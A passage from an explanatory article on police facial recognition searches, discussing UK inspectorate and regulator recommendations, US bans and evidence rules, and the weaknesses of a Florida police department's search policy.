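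Even a low success rate can be worthwhile if searches require few resources and officers reject the wrong candidates. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search any available image before closing an investigation. Its criticism in 2026 was about how police checked the results. But encouraging police to search every image will also add many poor ones, including images of turned faces, and each new list of strangers gives a reviewer another chance to make a mistake.

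### Safeguards

The inspectorate wants a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. A week earlier, the government had proposed an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The UK's data protection regulator has asked police for better training, senior oversight and clear records of where images come from. It found that forces complied with the rules less well in retrospective searches than in live scanning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

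At least 20 American jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, according to the ACLU. Detroit and Indiana allow it but prohibit an arrest based only on a search result and a photo lineup. That rule addresses the problem in Dillon's case because it requires evidence that doesn't depend on a suspect's resemblance to the person in the image.

Jacksonville Beach's written policy already described search results as "strictly investigative leads", but it didn't specify what further evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant, or what to tell the judge about the search. It also gave no guidance on how angle, lighting or resolution affects the result. A policy would be more useful than this general warning if it required officers to keep the original frame, record any edits, and give the judge the full candidate list with its scores and threshold.
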